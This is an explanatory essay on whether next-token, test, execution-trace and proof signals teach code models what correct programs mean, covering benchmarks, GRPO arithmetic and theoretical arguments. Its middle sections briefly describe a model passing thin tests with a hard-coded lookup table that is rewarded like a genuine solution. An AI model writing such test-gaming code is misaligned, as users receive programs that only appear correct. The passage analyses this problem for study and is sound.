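# Whether the training signal determines if code models learn what correctness means

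## What correct code is, and what training tells a model about it

Code models are language models that write computer programs. Given a request in English or the first lines of a function, they continue with code. They learn mostly from program text that people have published. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an early OpenAI code model trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. That training scored Codex only on how much probability it gave to each next piece of the text. Developers train newer models further by having them write programs, running those programs against tests and rewarding the ones that pass. Some developers also train models on records of programs running.

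A program is correct only if it does the right thing when it runs, and code models still write incorrect programs. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the training signal, which is what the model is scored on during training. They argue that a model that sees only program text never learns what programs do. Others answer that a model can learn the meaning of programs from text alone, or that later training mostly selects abilities the model already has. The disagreement is partly about experiments and partly about what "knowing what correct code is" means, since the phrase can refer to several abilities.

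### Programs, specifications and tests

A five-line function is enough to see most of the problem. It should return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n+1):
        total += i
    return total
```

Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so a function that sums the integers from 1 to n needs `range(1, n+1)`. A programmer who forgets this writes `range(1, n)`, and the function leaves out n without raising an error. The two versions differ by only two characters, but for n = 3 the correct one returns 6 and the other returns 3.

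The semantics of a program is what it does when run. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CODERL+*, give the usual formal picture. At any moment a program has a state, which is the list of its variables with their current values, and each statement is a rule for turning one state into the next. Once the input is fixed, the rules determine the whole sequence of states, and that sequence is the execution trace:

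$$\tau = (S_0, S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_{\text{final}})$$

Rename `total` to `s` everywhere in the function and the values run through the same sequence. Delete the `+1` and they don't.

A program's semantics can be judged right or wrong only against a specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do, whether in words, examples, tests or logic. The version with `range(1, n)` correctly adds up the numbers below n, and is wrong only if the specification includes n in the sum. Specifications in words tend to leave something out. *Accurate Programming* (2011), which teaches programming through the properties a program should have, works through almost the same exercise (a sum from 0 to n) and points out that the wording leaves open what the function should do when n is below 0. Both Python versions return 0 there because the range is empty, but the school formula n(n+1)/2 gives 3 for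 n = −3. So even the version with the right bound disagrees with the formula unless the specification restricts n to 0 or more. Functional correctness means that the program meets its specification on every allowed input.

Nobody can check a program on every input when there are infinitely many, so in practice people run unit tests, short checks that feed the program a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Chen and colleagues used passing such tests as their working definition of correctness, partly because human developers judge code the same way. They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

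A set of tests covers only a finite sample of the specification, so a small set can miss errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) retested models on HumanEval with many more tests, and almost all the scores dropped, by up to 19.3% when models had one attempt per problem. The enlarged version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests to each problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

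It is still a sample. Take the summing function in a language whose integers have a fixed size. Verus' *Loops and invariants*, a chapter from the guide to a tool that proves programs in the language Rust correct, contains just such a function with 32-bit integers, and the tool accepts it only under the condition that the true sum stays below 2³². Working out the arithmetic, the condition holds up to n = 92,681 and fails from there on. A thousand tests with n below 90,000 would all pass and show nothing of this. (Python's integers grow as needed, so the Python version escapes.)

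### Four things a model could have learned

Saying that a model has learned what correctness means could mean that it can write correct programs, predict what a given program does, or tell correct programs from incorrect ones. It could also mean that the model still aims at correctness when something else earns the reward, which is closer to motivation than ability. Researchers measure each of these differently.

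The standard measure of how well a model writes code is pass@1, the share of problems it solves with a single attempt. A problem counts as solved if the program passes all the tests, so pass@1 also counts incorrect programs whose errors the tests miss. To reduce noise, an evaluator can draw several programs for each problem, compute the fraction that pass, and average over the problems. Others generate one program per problem by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Codex's pass@1 on HumanEval was 28.8%. The more general pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k samples passes, and estimating it for large k takes more care.

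Output prediction measures whether a model can follow a program. The model reads a function and an input and must state what the function returns, without running it. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built 800 such problems for *CRUXEval* from Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model completes a line of the form `assert f(input) == ??`, and the answer is correct if the assertion holds. They filtered out heavy arithmetic so that a good programmer could solve each problem mentally in about a minute. One function strips every "a" from the end of a string and then every "e". Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because there is no "a" at the end to strip and only the two e's are removed. GPT-4 answered "xxxx". Yet when asked for an input that would produce "xxxxaa", GPT-4 found a valid one.

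In 2024, GPT-4 reached 81% on predicting the output of short functions when it could reason step by step first. *CWM* (2025) reports 94.3% on the same task for a 32-billion-parameter code model from Meta. Because short functions have become much less of an obstacle, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses longer executions and also tests whether models can predict the program's state at intermediate points, without tools or code execution.

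There are two common ways to test whether a model can tell correct programs from incorrect ones. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) shows a model 5,352 pairs of programs and asks it to pick the correct one in each pair without running any code. Random guessing would score 50%. The alternative is to show the model one program at a time and have it accept or reject each one. This requires reporting both error rates, because a judge that accepts everything gets every correct program right. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 accepted 46% of the correct Python programs and 35% of the incorrect ones. A judge that guessed at random would accept both kinds equally often, so only the 11-point difference reflects an ability to tell them apart. GPT-4 is an old model, and we can infer little about current models from these results. *Bias in the Loop*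 (2026) gives a more lasting warning that such verdicts shift with the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt, so an accuracy figure partly measures the prompt.

Aiming at correctness is the odd one out, because ordinary tests cannot measure it at all. Suppose that the only tests for the summing function are n = 0 and n = 3. The following line passes both:

```python
    return {0: 0, 3: 6}[n]
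```

The program looks up the two expected answers in a table and crashes on any other input. A model might write this program because it cannot write the loop, or it might do so even though it can, and the test score is the same in both cases. To measure aiming, an experimenter has to set up a task in which a program can earn the reward without meeting the specification, check the programs against tests the model never saw, and establish separately that the model can solve the task when only a correct solution earns the reward.

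*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced one of the main reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, observes that existing reinforcement-learning methods depend completely on the reward, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable. Its example is a dataset of mathematical solutions in which about 20% of the marks were wrong, even though trained annotators had carefully marked each step.

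The evidence is mixed on whether these are four separate abilities or four measures of the same one. Gu and colleagues found that among base models, which have not been fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples), those with higher HumanEval scores tended to be better at predicting outputs. They also tested models fine-tuned on material produced by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of these, WizardCoder 34B, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, up from 53.7% for its base model, Code Llama 34B, but was no better at predicting outputs.

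Output prediction can also improve without a matching improvement in fixing software. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites results from *CWM*, which tested training on execution traces with a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Output prediction rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, while the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for a model to fix, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. The two results are not fully comparable, because the output prediction scores were measured directly after the trace training and the SWE-bench scores after a further round of fine-tuning, which could have erased an effect. Still, a gain of 29 points on one test and none on the other is hard to explain if a single ability underlies both, so a claim about one of the four needs its own evidence.

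### The wrong bound under each signal

Start with next-token prediction. Le, Wang and colleagues, in *CodeRL*, write down the loss for training on pairs of a problem description D and a reference program with tokens w₁ to w_T:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, D)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. For each token in the reference program, the procedure adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, with the description and the reference's earlier tokens as context. Training on raw code files works the same way but without the description, and neither kind of training runs any of the code.

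Suppose the reference is the correct summing function. The second line contains the name `total`, and the model gives that name a probability of 0.5 and `s` the other 0.5. On the next line, a plus sign follows `range(1, n`, and the model splits its probability equally between the plus sign and a closing bracket. Both positions add the same amount to the loss, ln 2, or about 0.69. If the model were writing the code itself, choosing `s` would lead to the same function with a different variable name, while choosing the bracket would lead to a function that returns 3 instead of 6 for n = 3.

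The loss can favor the right bound over the wrong one. If most published functions of this kind contain the right bound, a model lowers its loss by learning to expect the plus sign after a description like "sum from 1 to n". But the formula has no term for what the program does, so the model can learn about that only through regularities in the text. When a file in the training data contains the wrong bound, the same formula trains the model to predict it.

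Le and colleagues object that next-token training does not use the unit tests that often come with the problem descriptions. They also point out that textual similarity is a poor guide to correctness. Chen and colleagues had measured it with BLEU, a score for the overlap between a text and a reference text, and found that on individual problems the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. In the summing function, for example, the version with the wrong bound differs from the reference by only two characters, while the one-line body `return n*(n+1)//2` is correct but shares almost nothing with it.

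Tests check what the code returns, not how it is written. With n = 0, both versions return 0 and pass. With n = 3, the correct version returns 6 and passes, while the wrong one returns 3 and fails. The wrong version's result is always too low by exactly n, so every allowed input except n = 0 exposes the bug, and only a very thin test suite would miss it. The overflow at 92,682 was easier to miss. A failed test gives no hint of where the mistake is. The result is the same for a five-line function with one bad bound as for a function full of nonsense.

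An execution trace is much more detailed. For n = 3, the two versions go through these values:

| Pass through the loop | `total` with `range(1, n+1)` | `total` with `range(1, n)` |
|---|---|---|
| before the loop | 0 | 0 |
| i = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| i = 2 | 3 | 3 |
| i = 3 | 6 | (the loop has ended) |

In the training data for *CWM*, a trace alternates between the local variables just before a line runs and the line itself, and an ellipsis replaces values that have not changed. The team at Meta collected such traces for more than 120 million Python functions. Full traces get long when a loop runs many times, so Jiang and colleagues ask a model only for the last value of each variable. For the wrong version above, with n = 3, the right answer is `i` = 2 and `total` = 3.

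That is the right answer, but it shows the limit of this signal. A trace accurately records what a program does, whether or not the program is correct. A model that learns both columns of the table has learned what two programs do, but neither column marks 3 as a mistake. Meta's team deliberately kept a balance of correct and incorrect solutions when it traced answers to programming contests. Trace training is therefore directly relevant to predicting outputs. It helps a model write correct programs only if the model connects what a program does with what someone asked for, and whether it does so has to be tested by experiment.

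A proof covers all the allowed inputs at once. Prusti's *Loop Invariants*, a page from the manual of another tool for proving Rust programs correct, uses nearly the same function, with x in place of n. The specification has two parts: a precondition, x ≥ 0, and a postcondition, that the result equals x(x+1)/2. The loop starts with i = 1 and sum = 0 and runs while i ≤ x, each time adding i to the sum and then raising i by 1. To get through the loop, the proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here it is

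$$\text{sum} = \frac{(i-1)\,i}{2}$$

At the start, the invariant is 0 = 0. If it holds before a pass, adding i makes the sum i(i+1)/2, and increasing i by 1 makes the invariant true again. When the loop ends, i equals x + 1, so by the invariant the sum is x(x+1)/2, as specified.

If we change the loop to run only while i < x, the invariant still holds after each pass. But for any x of 1 or more, the loop ends with i equal to x and a sum of (x−1)x/2, which is x too small. The claim is therefore false and has no proof, regardless of which inputs we test.

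However, a proof establishes only that the program meets the stated specification, and a wrong program can meet a weak one. If the specification required only that the result be at least 0, both versions would meet it, and so would a function that always returns 0. Stating the full specification can itself take a small program, which can also be wrong. For the Verus function, Verus' *Recursion and loops* defines the required sum recursively, as 0 for n = 0 and otherwise n plus the sum for n − 1.

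A verifier can reject a program because the program is wrong or because a correct program lacks a valid proof. Prusti at first rejects the correct loop, reporting that the postcondition might not hold, because without an invariant it has no information about how the loop changes the sum. The Verus version of the loop counts with a variable `idx` and needs the invariant `idx <= n`. With `idx < n` instead, the proof fails after the last pass even though the program is correct, because the invariant is off by one. A training procedure that scores only whether the checker accepts cannot distinguish these failures from wrong programs.

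The signals also differ in what a person has to supply, which matters a good deal for how much training data there can be.

| Signal | What someone has to supply | Inputs it covers | Does it locate the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | program text | none in particular | yes, if the reference text is correct |
| Test result | inputs and expected results | the tested ones | no |
| Execution trace | inputs and a working interpreter | the ones that were run | only beside the trace of a correct program |
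| Proof | a logical specification, usually with invariants | all allowed ones | roughly, at the claim that the tool cannot prove |

Program text is abundant, and producing execution traces takes only computing time. But someone who knows what the program is for has to supply the expected results and logical specifications.

### From a test result to a changed model

A pass or a fail changes a model only when a training procedure uses it to adjust the model's probabilities. For code, the usual procedure is reinforcement learning with a test-based reward. The model writes a program, a computer runs it against the tests, and the reward is 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 otherwise, as in the set-up of Jiang and colleagues.

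A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath*. Its idea is to judge each program against the others that the model wrote for the same problem. The model samples a group of G programs with rewards R₁ to R_G, and program i gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

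where std is the standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of a program with a positive advantage more probable and those of a program with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the number.

Suppose the model writes the summing function eight times. Two programs have the right bound and pass, and the other six have the wrong bound and fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. A passing program gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. (Some implementations compute the variance by dividing by one less than the number of programs, as the derivation in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, which gives about +1.62 and −0.54.) With k passes among G programs, each passing program gets √((G−k)/k), so a pass counts for more when passes are rarer. A single pass in eight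 would get about +2.65.

Every token of a program receives the same advantage. In a failing program, the harmless `total = 0` gets −0.58, exactly like the closing bracket that cuts the range short. Comparing programs within the group still helps locate the error. All eight programs begin with `total = 0`. Two of them raise its probability with an advantage of 1.73 and six lower it with an advantage of −0.58. These effects nearly cancel, though not exactly, because the objective also divides by the length of each program. The programs first differ after `range(1, n`. The plus sign occurs only in programs that passed and the bracket only in programs that failed, so the updates at this point all favor the plus sign over the bracket. GRPO finds the faulty token by statistics over samples, without any representation of what the token does. It works well here because the eight programs are identical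 apart from the bound. When long programs differ in fifty places, the single advantage for each program is spread over all fifty.

If none of the eight programs passes, every reward is 0, the mean is 0 and so is every advantage, so the problem provides no training signal. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that the same thing happens when all the samples pass. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that discards both kinds of problem and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. This keeps training efficient, but the model still learns nothing from the problems on which it always fails.

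*NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary program with the maximum reward to the group so that the model can learn from the failures. With eight failures, the mean of the nine rewards becomes 1/9, and each real program gets an advantage of about −0.35. The model becomes less likely to repeat any of the eight, which encourages some exploration but gives it no information about which other program would be better. For groups in which every program passes, one can instead append artificial failures, which restores a positive advantage for the real programs. *Save Your Saturated Data* derives that this advantage keeps growing as one appends more failures, and reports that a larger advantage does not improve performance.

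The formula uses only the rewards, so any flaw in the tests carries over into the advantages. If the one test for the summing function is n = 0, all eight programs pass, the advantages are zero, and the probability of the wrong bound doesn't change. If the tests are n = 0 and n = 3 and one of the two passing programs is the lookup table, it gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the loop.

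## The view that training must show the model what programs do

Next-token training never runs any code, so it is a natural place to look for the reason that models write wrong programs. No single paper sets out the whole argument, but its steps recur in work from 2020 to 2026:

1. Training changes a model only in ways that lower its loss.
2. On program text, the loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Nothing in it depends on what the program does.
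3. Programs with nearly the same text can behave differently, and programs with very different text can behave the same.
4. Whether a program is correct depends on its behavior.
5. So a model that trains only on program text has no reliable route to correct programs.

Jiang and colleagues describe a mismatch between the goals of pre-training and evaluation. Pre-training, the long first phase of training on published text, fits the model to the distribution of that text, without direct supervision from tests or execution results. Evaluation measures whether the model's code executes correctly.

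Le and colleagues point out another problem, which appears only when the model writes code. During training, the model always continues the reference program. When it writes, it continues its own text, including any mistakes, and the errors accumulate. Suppose it has just written `range(1, n)` in the summing function. It could still correct the function by ending with `return total + n`. But the training programs seldom needed that correction, so the model will probably write `return total`.

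The word "reliable" in the conclusion allows two readings. The strong claim is that no amount of program text can teach a model program semantics. The weak claim is that text does teach semantics, but unreliably or inefficiently. One model that learned semantics from text alone would refute the strong claim but not the weak one. An experiment with programs for a simulated robot named Karel tested for signs of such learning.

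### A learner given only Java code

The clearest defense of the strong claim comes from linguistics. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They define form as the observable part of a language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside the language. For English, this is what the speaker intends to communicate. In their best-known example, an octopus taps an undersea cable that two people use to exchange messages. It learns to imitate one of them from the statistics of the messages, but has nothing useful to offer when the other asks for help against a bear.

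For programs, the definition of meaning is simpler. The meaning of a Java program is the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. Bender and Koller imagine training a language model of any design, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model gets only the code, without a compiler, bytecode (the lower-level instructions that a Java compiler produces) or sample inputs and outputs. It must then execute a program and produce the right output.

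Bender and Koller admit that this test is unfair, and the unfairness is their point. A system that has learned what Java means can execute Java, and in their view the text of Java programs contains no information about how to execute them. They say explicitly that their argument does not depend on how much text the learner sees.

One objection is that GitHub does contain inputs and outputs, because programmers publish unit tests along with their code. A line such as `assert sum_to(3) == 6` states what the function returns for one input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such tests. They add that a developer would have to equip the model to identify and interpret unit tests, and that it would then have partial grounding (a link from the text to something outside it) and would no longer be learning from form alone.

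This concession greatly weakens the strong claim. Real code models train on files that include tests, so the claim in its pure form does not apply to them. The condition about special equipment is also doubtful. A model could learn that the number after `==` tends to depend on the function and argument before it without identifying the line as a test. Whether models actually learn this is an empirical question, and the Java example is not enough to answer it.

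Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that followed, shows that as a prediction about behavior, the claim is only that a text-only system will fail some unspecified test. Bender and Koller did make one specific prediction, that GPT-2 and any other pure language model could not do simple arithmetic. According to Michael, the blogger Gwern Branwen then tried their arithmetic questions on GPT-3, which got them right. Michael replies that the examples were meant to illustrate what the training data lacks, not as diagnostic tests. That is probably what Bender and Koller intended, but it also means that no success on a particular task can count against the claim, which makes it hard to use in a dispute about what code models have learned.

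### What a learner could get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the question about unit tests mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They asked whether assertions would be enough for even an ideal learner to learn meaning.

An assertion, in their sense, is the answer to a question of one kind: do two expressions have the same value at a given place in a program? They model it on the Python line `assert e1 == e2`. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to pass, so a large collection of code contains some of these answers. The proof is far more generous and lets the learner ask about any two expressions in any context, where the context κ is the text before and after the expression. If ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of the expression e in that context, the answer in the language L is

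$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To emulate the semantics of a language, the learner needs two programs. The first takes an expression on its own, uses finitely many of these questions, and produces a representation of the expression. The second takes the representations of two expressions and a context, and determines, without using any questions, whether the expressions have the same value in that context. It must be right for every pair of valid expressions in every context. The same two programs must also work for every language in a given class, because the learner is not told in advance which one it is learning.

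Merrill and colleagues first prove that this is possible when each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property they call strong transparency. Plain arithmetic is an example. The first program goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals the given expression. It stops at the first match and returns that string's position in the list. For `2+2` and `3+1` it stops at the same string, `4`, so both get the same number. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list. The second program only has to compare the two numbers. Since values do not depend on context, the result holds wherever the expressions occur.

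Python is not like this, because it has variables:

```python
x = 2
print(x + 6)
```

Here `x + 6` has the value 8. If the first line were `x = 3`, it would have the value 9, and without a first line it would have no value. No single position in the list can represent `x + 6`, so the method fails.

Emulation may still be possible by another method. The representation could be the text `x + 6`, and the second program, which sees the context, could look up `x` and do the addition if it contains the rules of Python. Merrill and colleagues note in an appendix that emulation is always possible when the class contains only one language and its values are computable. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, a follow-up from 2022, points out that strong transparency is enough for emulation but may not be necessary.

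The impossibility proof therefore needs something that the learner does not know. Merrill and colleagues construct a class of languages based on Python that differ only in the value of one constant, M. It may be any natural number, or infinity. The programs in each language look like this, with a specific number in place of `n`:

```python
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each language also contains the same program with `print(True)` as its last line. The learner has to work out when `leq()` and `True` have the same value, which is whenever n is smaller than M.

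Suppose that M is infinite. Every query about whether `leq()` equals `True` then returns yes. The first program has to stop making queries at some point, so suppose that the largest n it queried was 1,000. In the language where M is 1,001, the same queries return the same answers, so the first program produces the same representations. But for n = 1,001, `leq()` is true in the first language and false in the second. The second program receives identical representations and an identical context in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. If the first program had queried larger numbers, a larger M would have caused the same failure.

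The proof is sound, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The learner faces infinitely many candidate languages with no prior reason to prefer any of them, it must finish asking questions before it learns which n it will face, and it must never make a mistake. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this last requirement and leave a probabilistic version of their definition as an open question. They also point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by binary search, which takes at most 20 questions for n up to a million.

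Seeing programs run also gives a learner no advantage under the theorem. In this class of languages, a program prints only `True` or `False`. Someone who ran the programs for n up to 1,000 would see `True` every time, whether M was infinite or 1,001. The learner fails because it has only finite evidence, and the output of finitely many runs is still finite evidence. A practical example is the summing function with unsigned 32-bit integers, where no run reveals that the integers have a maximum size until the sum exceeds it. A learner could find that maximum in text, by reading the language's manual.

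The theorem supports a qualified version of the strong claim. As Merrill and colleagues roughly put it, assertions do not always contain enough information to emulate an unknown language perfectly. The theorem does not imply that a model trained on Python files cannot learn how `x = 2` affects `x + 6`.

### How builders of code models state the claim

People who build code models have mostly made a more practical argument. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *How could Neural Networks understand Programs?*, start from operational semantics, the branch of programming-language theory that defines a program's meaning by the changes it makes to the machine's memory. Their rule for an assignment is

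$$\frac{\langle E, s\rangle \Longrightarrow V}{\langle L := E,\; s\rangle \rightarrow s \uplus (L \mapsto V)}$$

The line above the bar is the condition that the expression E has the value V in the state s. The line below gives the result of assigning E to the location L, which is the same state except that L now holds V. In the summing function, if `total` is 1 and `i` is 2, then `total += i` sets `total` to 3. If `total` is 3 and `i` is 3, the same line sets `total` to 6. The source code contains the line but not these states. Peng and colleagues conclude that learning directly from source code will limit a model's understanding of programs.

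"Limit" is a weak claim, and their own remedy avoids running programs. They considered collecting real states that way, but judged it too slow and too risky for large or malicious software. Their model, OSCAR, instead learns from a compiler's intermediate representation, a translation of the program in which each instruction performs one basic operation, and from facts about possible states that analysis tools derive without running the program. To deal with the third premise of the argument, they train the model to give similar representations to versions of one program that a compiler has optimized in different ways, since these can look very different but compute the same thing.

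This training does not involve running any programs. The analysis tools compute their facts from the program and the rules of the language, so anyone who knows those rules can work out a good deal about a program's behavior from its text. The text of a single program does not contain the rules, however. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can infer them from a very large number of programs, which is a narrower question than "text versus execution" suggests.

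Le and colleagues also took a moderate position in 2022. They objected that the unit tests go unused and called next-token prediction "not ideal" for writing whole programs, but they kept training on text. They enlarged the collection of Python code tenfold and added next-token prediction to the pre-training of their base model, CodeT5, which had previously learned mainly by filling in gaps. They then trained the model with rewards from tests, giving 1 for passing all of them, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for failing to compile. This approach makes sense only if text teaches a model much of what it needs. Even with the rewards, their models solved little more than 2% of the problems in APPS, a difficult benchmark that includes competition problems, on the first attempt. Such poor results made it reasonable to suspect the training signal, although a small model or too little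 data could produce the same failures.

By 2025 the wording had become more forceful, with Jiang and colleagues calling the mismatch between pre-training and correctness fundamental. They also criticize test-based rewards, because a pass or a fail gives so little information about what happened during the run, and they report that training on these rewards barely improved a model's ability to infer the final values of variables. They claim that a model that cannot reason about what a loop does will inevitably write flawed loops, which is too strong to accept without evidence. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, fine-tuning made WizardCoder much better at writing programs but no better at predicting outputs, so the two abilities can at least improve separately.

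*CWM* presents the claim as a belief. It says that learning to predict code line by line is not sufficient, because mastering coding requires understanding what code does as well as what it looks like. Its premise is that teaching a model semantics should help it write code, and Meta built the model partly so that others could investigate this. As in the work of Le and colleagues, the new training signal is added to the old one, with ordinary pre-training first and execution traces in a middle phase.

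Du, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Position Paper*, come closer to the strong claim in tone. They write that language models learn surface patterns well but lack genuine understanding of program semantics. They want new training tasks that simulate execution, with type systems and formal verification used alongside the model. Their evidence is mostly errors that models make, from code that doesn't compile to algorithms that miss an edge case.

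Errors are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. Michael gives an example from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Asked to complete "A robin is not a", BERT ranked "robin" first. That is false, but BERT's training had scored it only on which word was likely. A code model that reproduces a common bug may likewise have learned that the bug is common. Du and colleagues themselves cite research into whether a model's internal states indicate that its code is wrong. Such a signal would be hard to explain if the model had learned nothing about what the code does.

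The argument still appears in two papers from 2026. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, a survey, describes it as a fundamental criticism of current language models that they treat code as text, because next-token prediction models correlations between tokens and not the causal dynamics of the code. The survey concludes, more cautiously, that such training "may fail to capture" how programs execute.

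*CodeAlchemy* (2026) claims that next-token prediction gives a sparse signal for semantics, and that from a line such as `x = foo(y)`, models learn the syntax but not which values `x` takes or which branches execute. To remedy this, the project instrumented four million files in 14 languages, discarded about three quarters of the code because its results varied from run to run, and obtained 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces. It also produced a benchmark of 1,050 execution-prediction tasks, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) matched the right answer exactly in only 5.6% of cases.

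That figure fits the weak claim much better than the strong one. Exact matching gives no credit for an answer that is mostly right, and the same model scored 30.8% on the traces themselves by a measure that gives partial credit. Difficulty with these tasks also doesn't imply that models cannot follow programs at all, given how well *CWM* predicts the outputs of short functions. Sonnet 4.5 has also gone through more than next-token training, so its results are poor evidence of what text alone can or cannot teach.

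### What does not follow from the loss

The strong claim follows from the five-step argument only if we add the premise that a model learns only what its loss has a term for. This premise is false, as examples from people who make the argument show. The next-token loss has no term for syntax, yet *CodeAlchemy* grants that code models learn syntax, and Bender and Koller cite evidence that language models learn subject-verb agreement. The models learn these things because knowing them makes the next token easier to predict.

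A defender of the strong claim can answer that syntax is a pattern within the text, while behavior lies outside it. That is a better argument, but it replaces the point about the loss with a different one, about whether text carries information about behavior. For real code, some of it plainly does. Take the line

```python
assert sum_to(3) == 6
```

and suppose that a model knows only that a single digit comes after `==`. If it gives each of the ten digits the same probability, the digit 6 adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the loss. A model that can work out the sum gives 6 a probability near 1 and adds almost nothing. The loss still has no term for behavior, but here it rewards a model for computing what the function returns.

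The same calculation shows why the weak claim is plausible. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is of this kind. Learning to compute them all would lower the average loss by about 0.00023 per token. Suppose also that one token in 100 is a choice between two variable names, such as `total` and `s`, and that a model can learn to predict it from the programmer's habits. Learning to do so would lower the average loss by up to 0.0069 per token, thirty times as much. These proportions are invented for illustration, but if those in real code are similar, training will reward a model for learning naming habits long before it rewards learning to add.

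Next-token prediction itself is not the obstacle either. *CWM* learns from execution traces as it learns from source code, by predicting the next token. The loss function is the same, and only the text has changed. A program's behavior determines a large share of the tokens in a trace, but directly determines few of the tokens in an ordinary source file. Anyone who thinks that training on traces teaches semantics therefore accepts that next-token prediction can teach it from suitable text. The remaining dispute is about how much of that text people have already published.

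If text teaches the rules only "inefficiently", a model that sees enough of it will eventually learn them, and traces would save time and computing power. But if text teaches them "unreliably", a model may instead learn a shortcut that works for most of its training text. It might complete `assert sum_to(3) ==` correctly because the sum 1 + 2 + 3 appears in many tutorials, then fail on `sum_to(37)`, which is 703. More text would correct this only if it contained enough cases where the shortcut gives the wrong number.

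## The view that models can learn program meaning from text

The opposing view is that published code contains plenty of such cases, because people ran most of it before publishing it. A programmer who writes the summing function with `range(1, n)` will probably test it with `n = 3`, get 3 instead of 6, and fix the bound before the file ends up in a training set. Although training runs no code, the result of the programmer's test affected the text available to learn from.

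If 30% of programmers get the bound wrong in their first draft and nine out of ten of them fix it before publishing, only 3% of published functions will have the wrong bound. A model trained on first drafts would learn to give the plus sign a probability of 0.70, and one trained on the published files would learn 0.97. These figures are hypothetical. Bugs that appear only on rare inputs will survive more often, because the programmers never saw them.

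This selection could still leave the model with nothing more than a habit of writing a plus sign after `n` in functions of this kind. Other published text is more informative. Programmers post example calls with their results, error messages beside the code that caused them, and corrections with a note on what was wrong. A correction to the summing function might look like this, with a minus sign before the old line and a plus sign before the new one:

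```text
sum_to(3) returns 3, should be 6
-    for i in range(1, n):
+    for i in range(1, n+1):
```

Unlike an execution trace, the note gives both the actual result and the intended one. A model can predict the new line better if it works out that the old loop stops one number early. It could also learn to add `+1` whenever a note mentions a result that is too small, which would often be right but sometimes badly wrong.

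### How well text prediction and correctness align

Zhao (2026) argues in *Why Code, Why Now* that the goal of predicting text is unusually well aligned with the goal of writing working programs, mainly because programmers have such good tools for checking code. A compiler rejects any program with a syntax error, and type checkers point to the line where two parts of a program don't fit together. Functions also tend to compute the same thing wherever they appear, so what a model learns from one project carries over to others.

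Zhao thinks these properties make models less likely to learn shortcuts. An image classifier can do well by recognizing the background instead of the object, because nothing forces it to use the object. A program that merely resembles working code often fails to compile, so fewer such programs are published. Zhao also doubts that the amount of code explains the success of code models, since there is even more ordinary prose to train on.

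There is also a more formal part to the argument. A model that trains on published programs sees almost only valid ones, and nobody labels the invalid ones for it. In a classic result from 1967, Gold proved that for most classes of languages, a learner that sees only valid strings cannot work out which language they come from. But a code model doesn't need to do that. It only has to produce more valid strings, a task that Kleinberg and Mullainathan formalized in 2024. Let x₁, x₂, … be a list that eventually includes every string of an unknown infinite language L. A generator G succeeds if from some point N on, every string it produces belongs to L and is new:

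$$G(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \in L \quad\text{and}\quad G(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \notin \{x_1, \ldots, x_n\} \quad\text{for all } n \ge N$$

Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that generating valid strings from a language L is possible for strictly more classes of languages than identifying L. The generator can produce strings from only part of L without ever determining L's boundary. By analogy, a code model could write valid Python indefinitely without being able to determine whether an unusual program is valid. Zhao denies that code models understand their programming languages in any complete sense.

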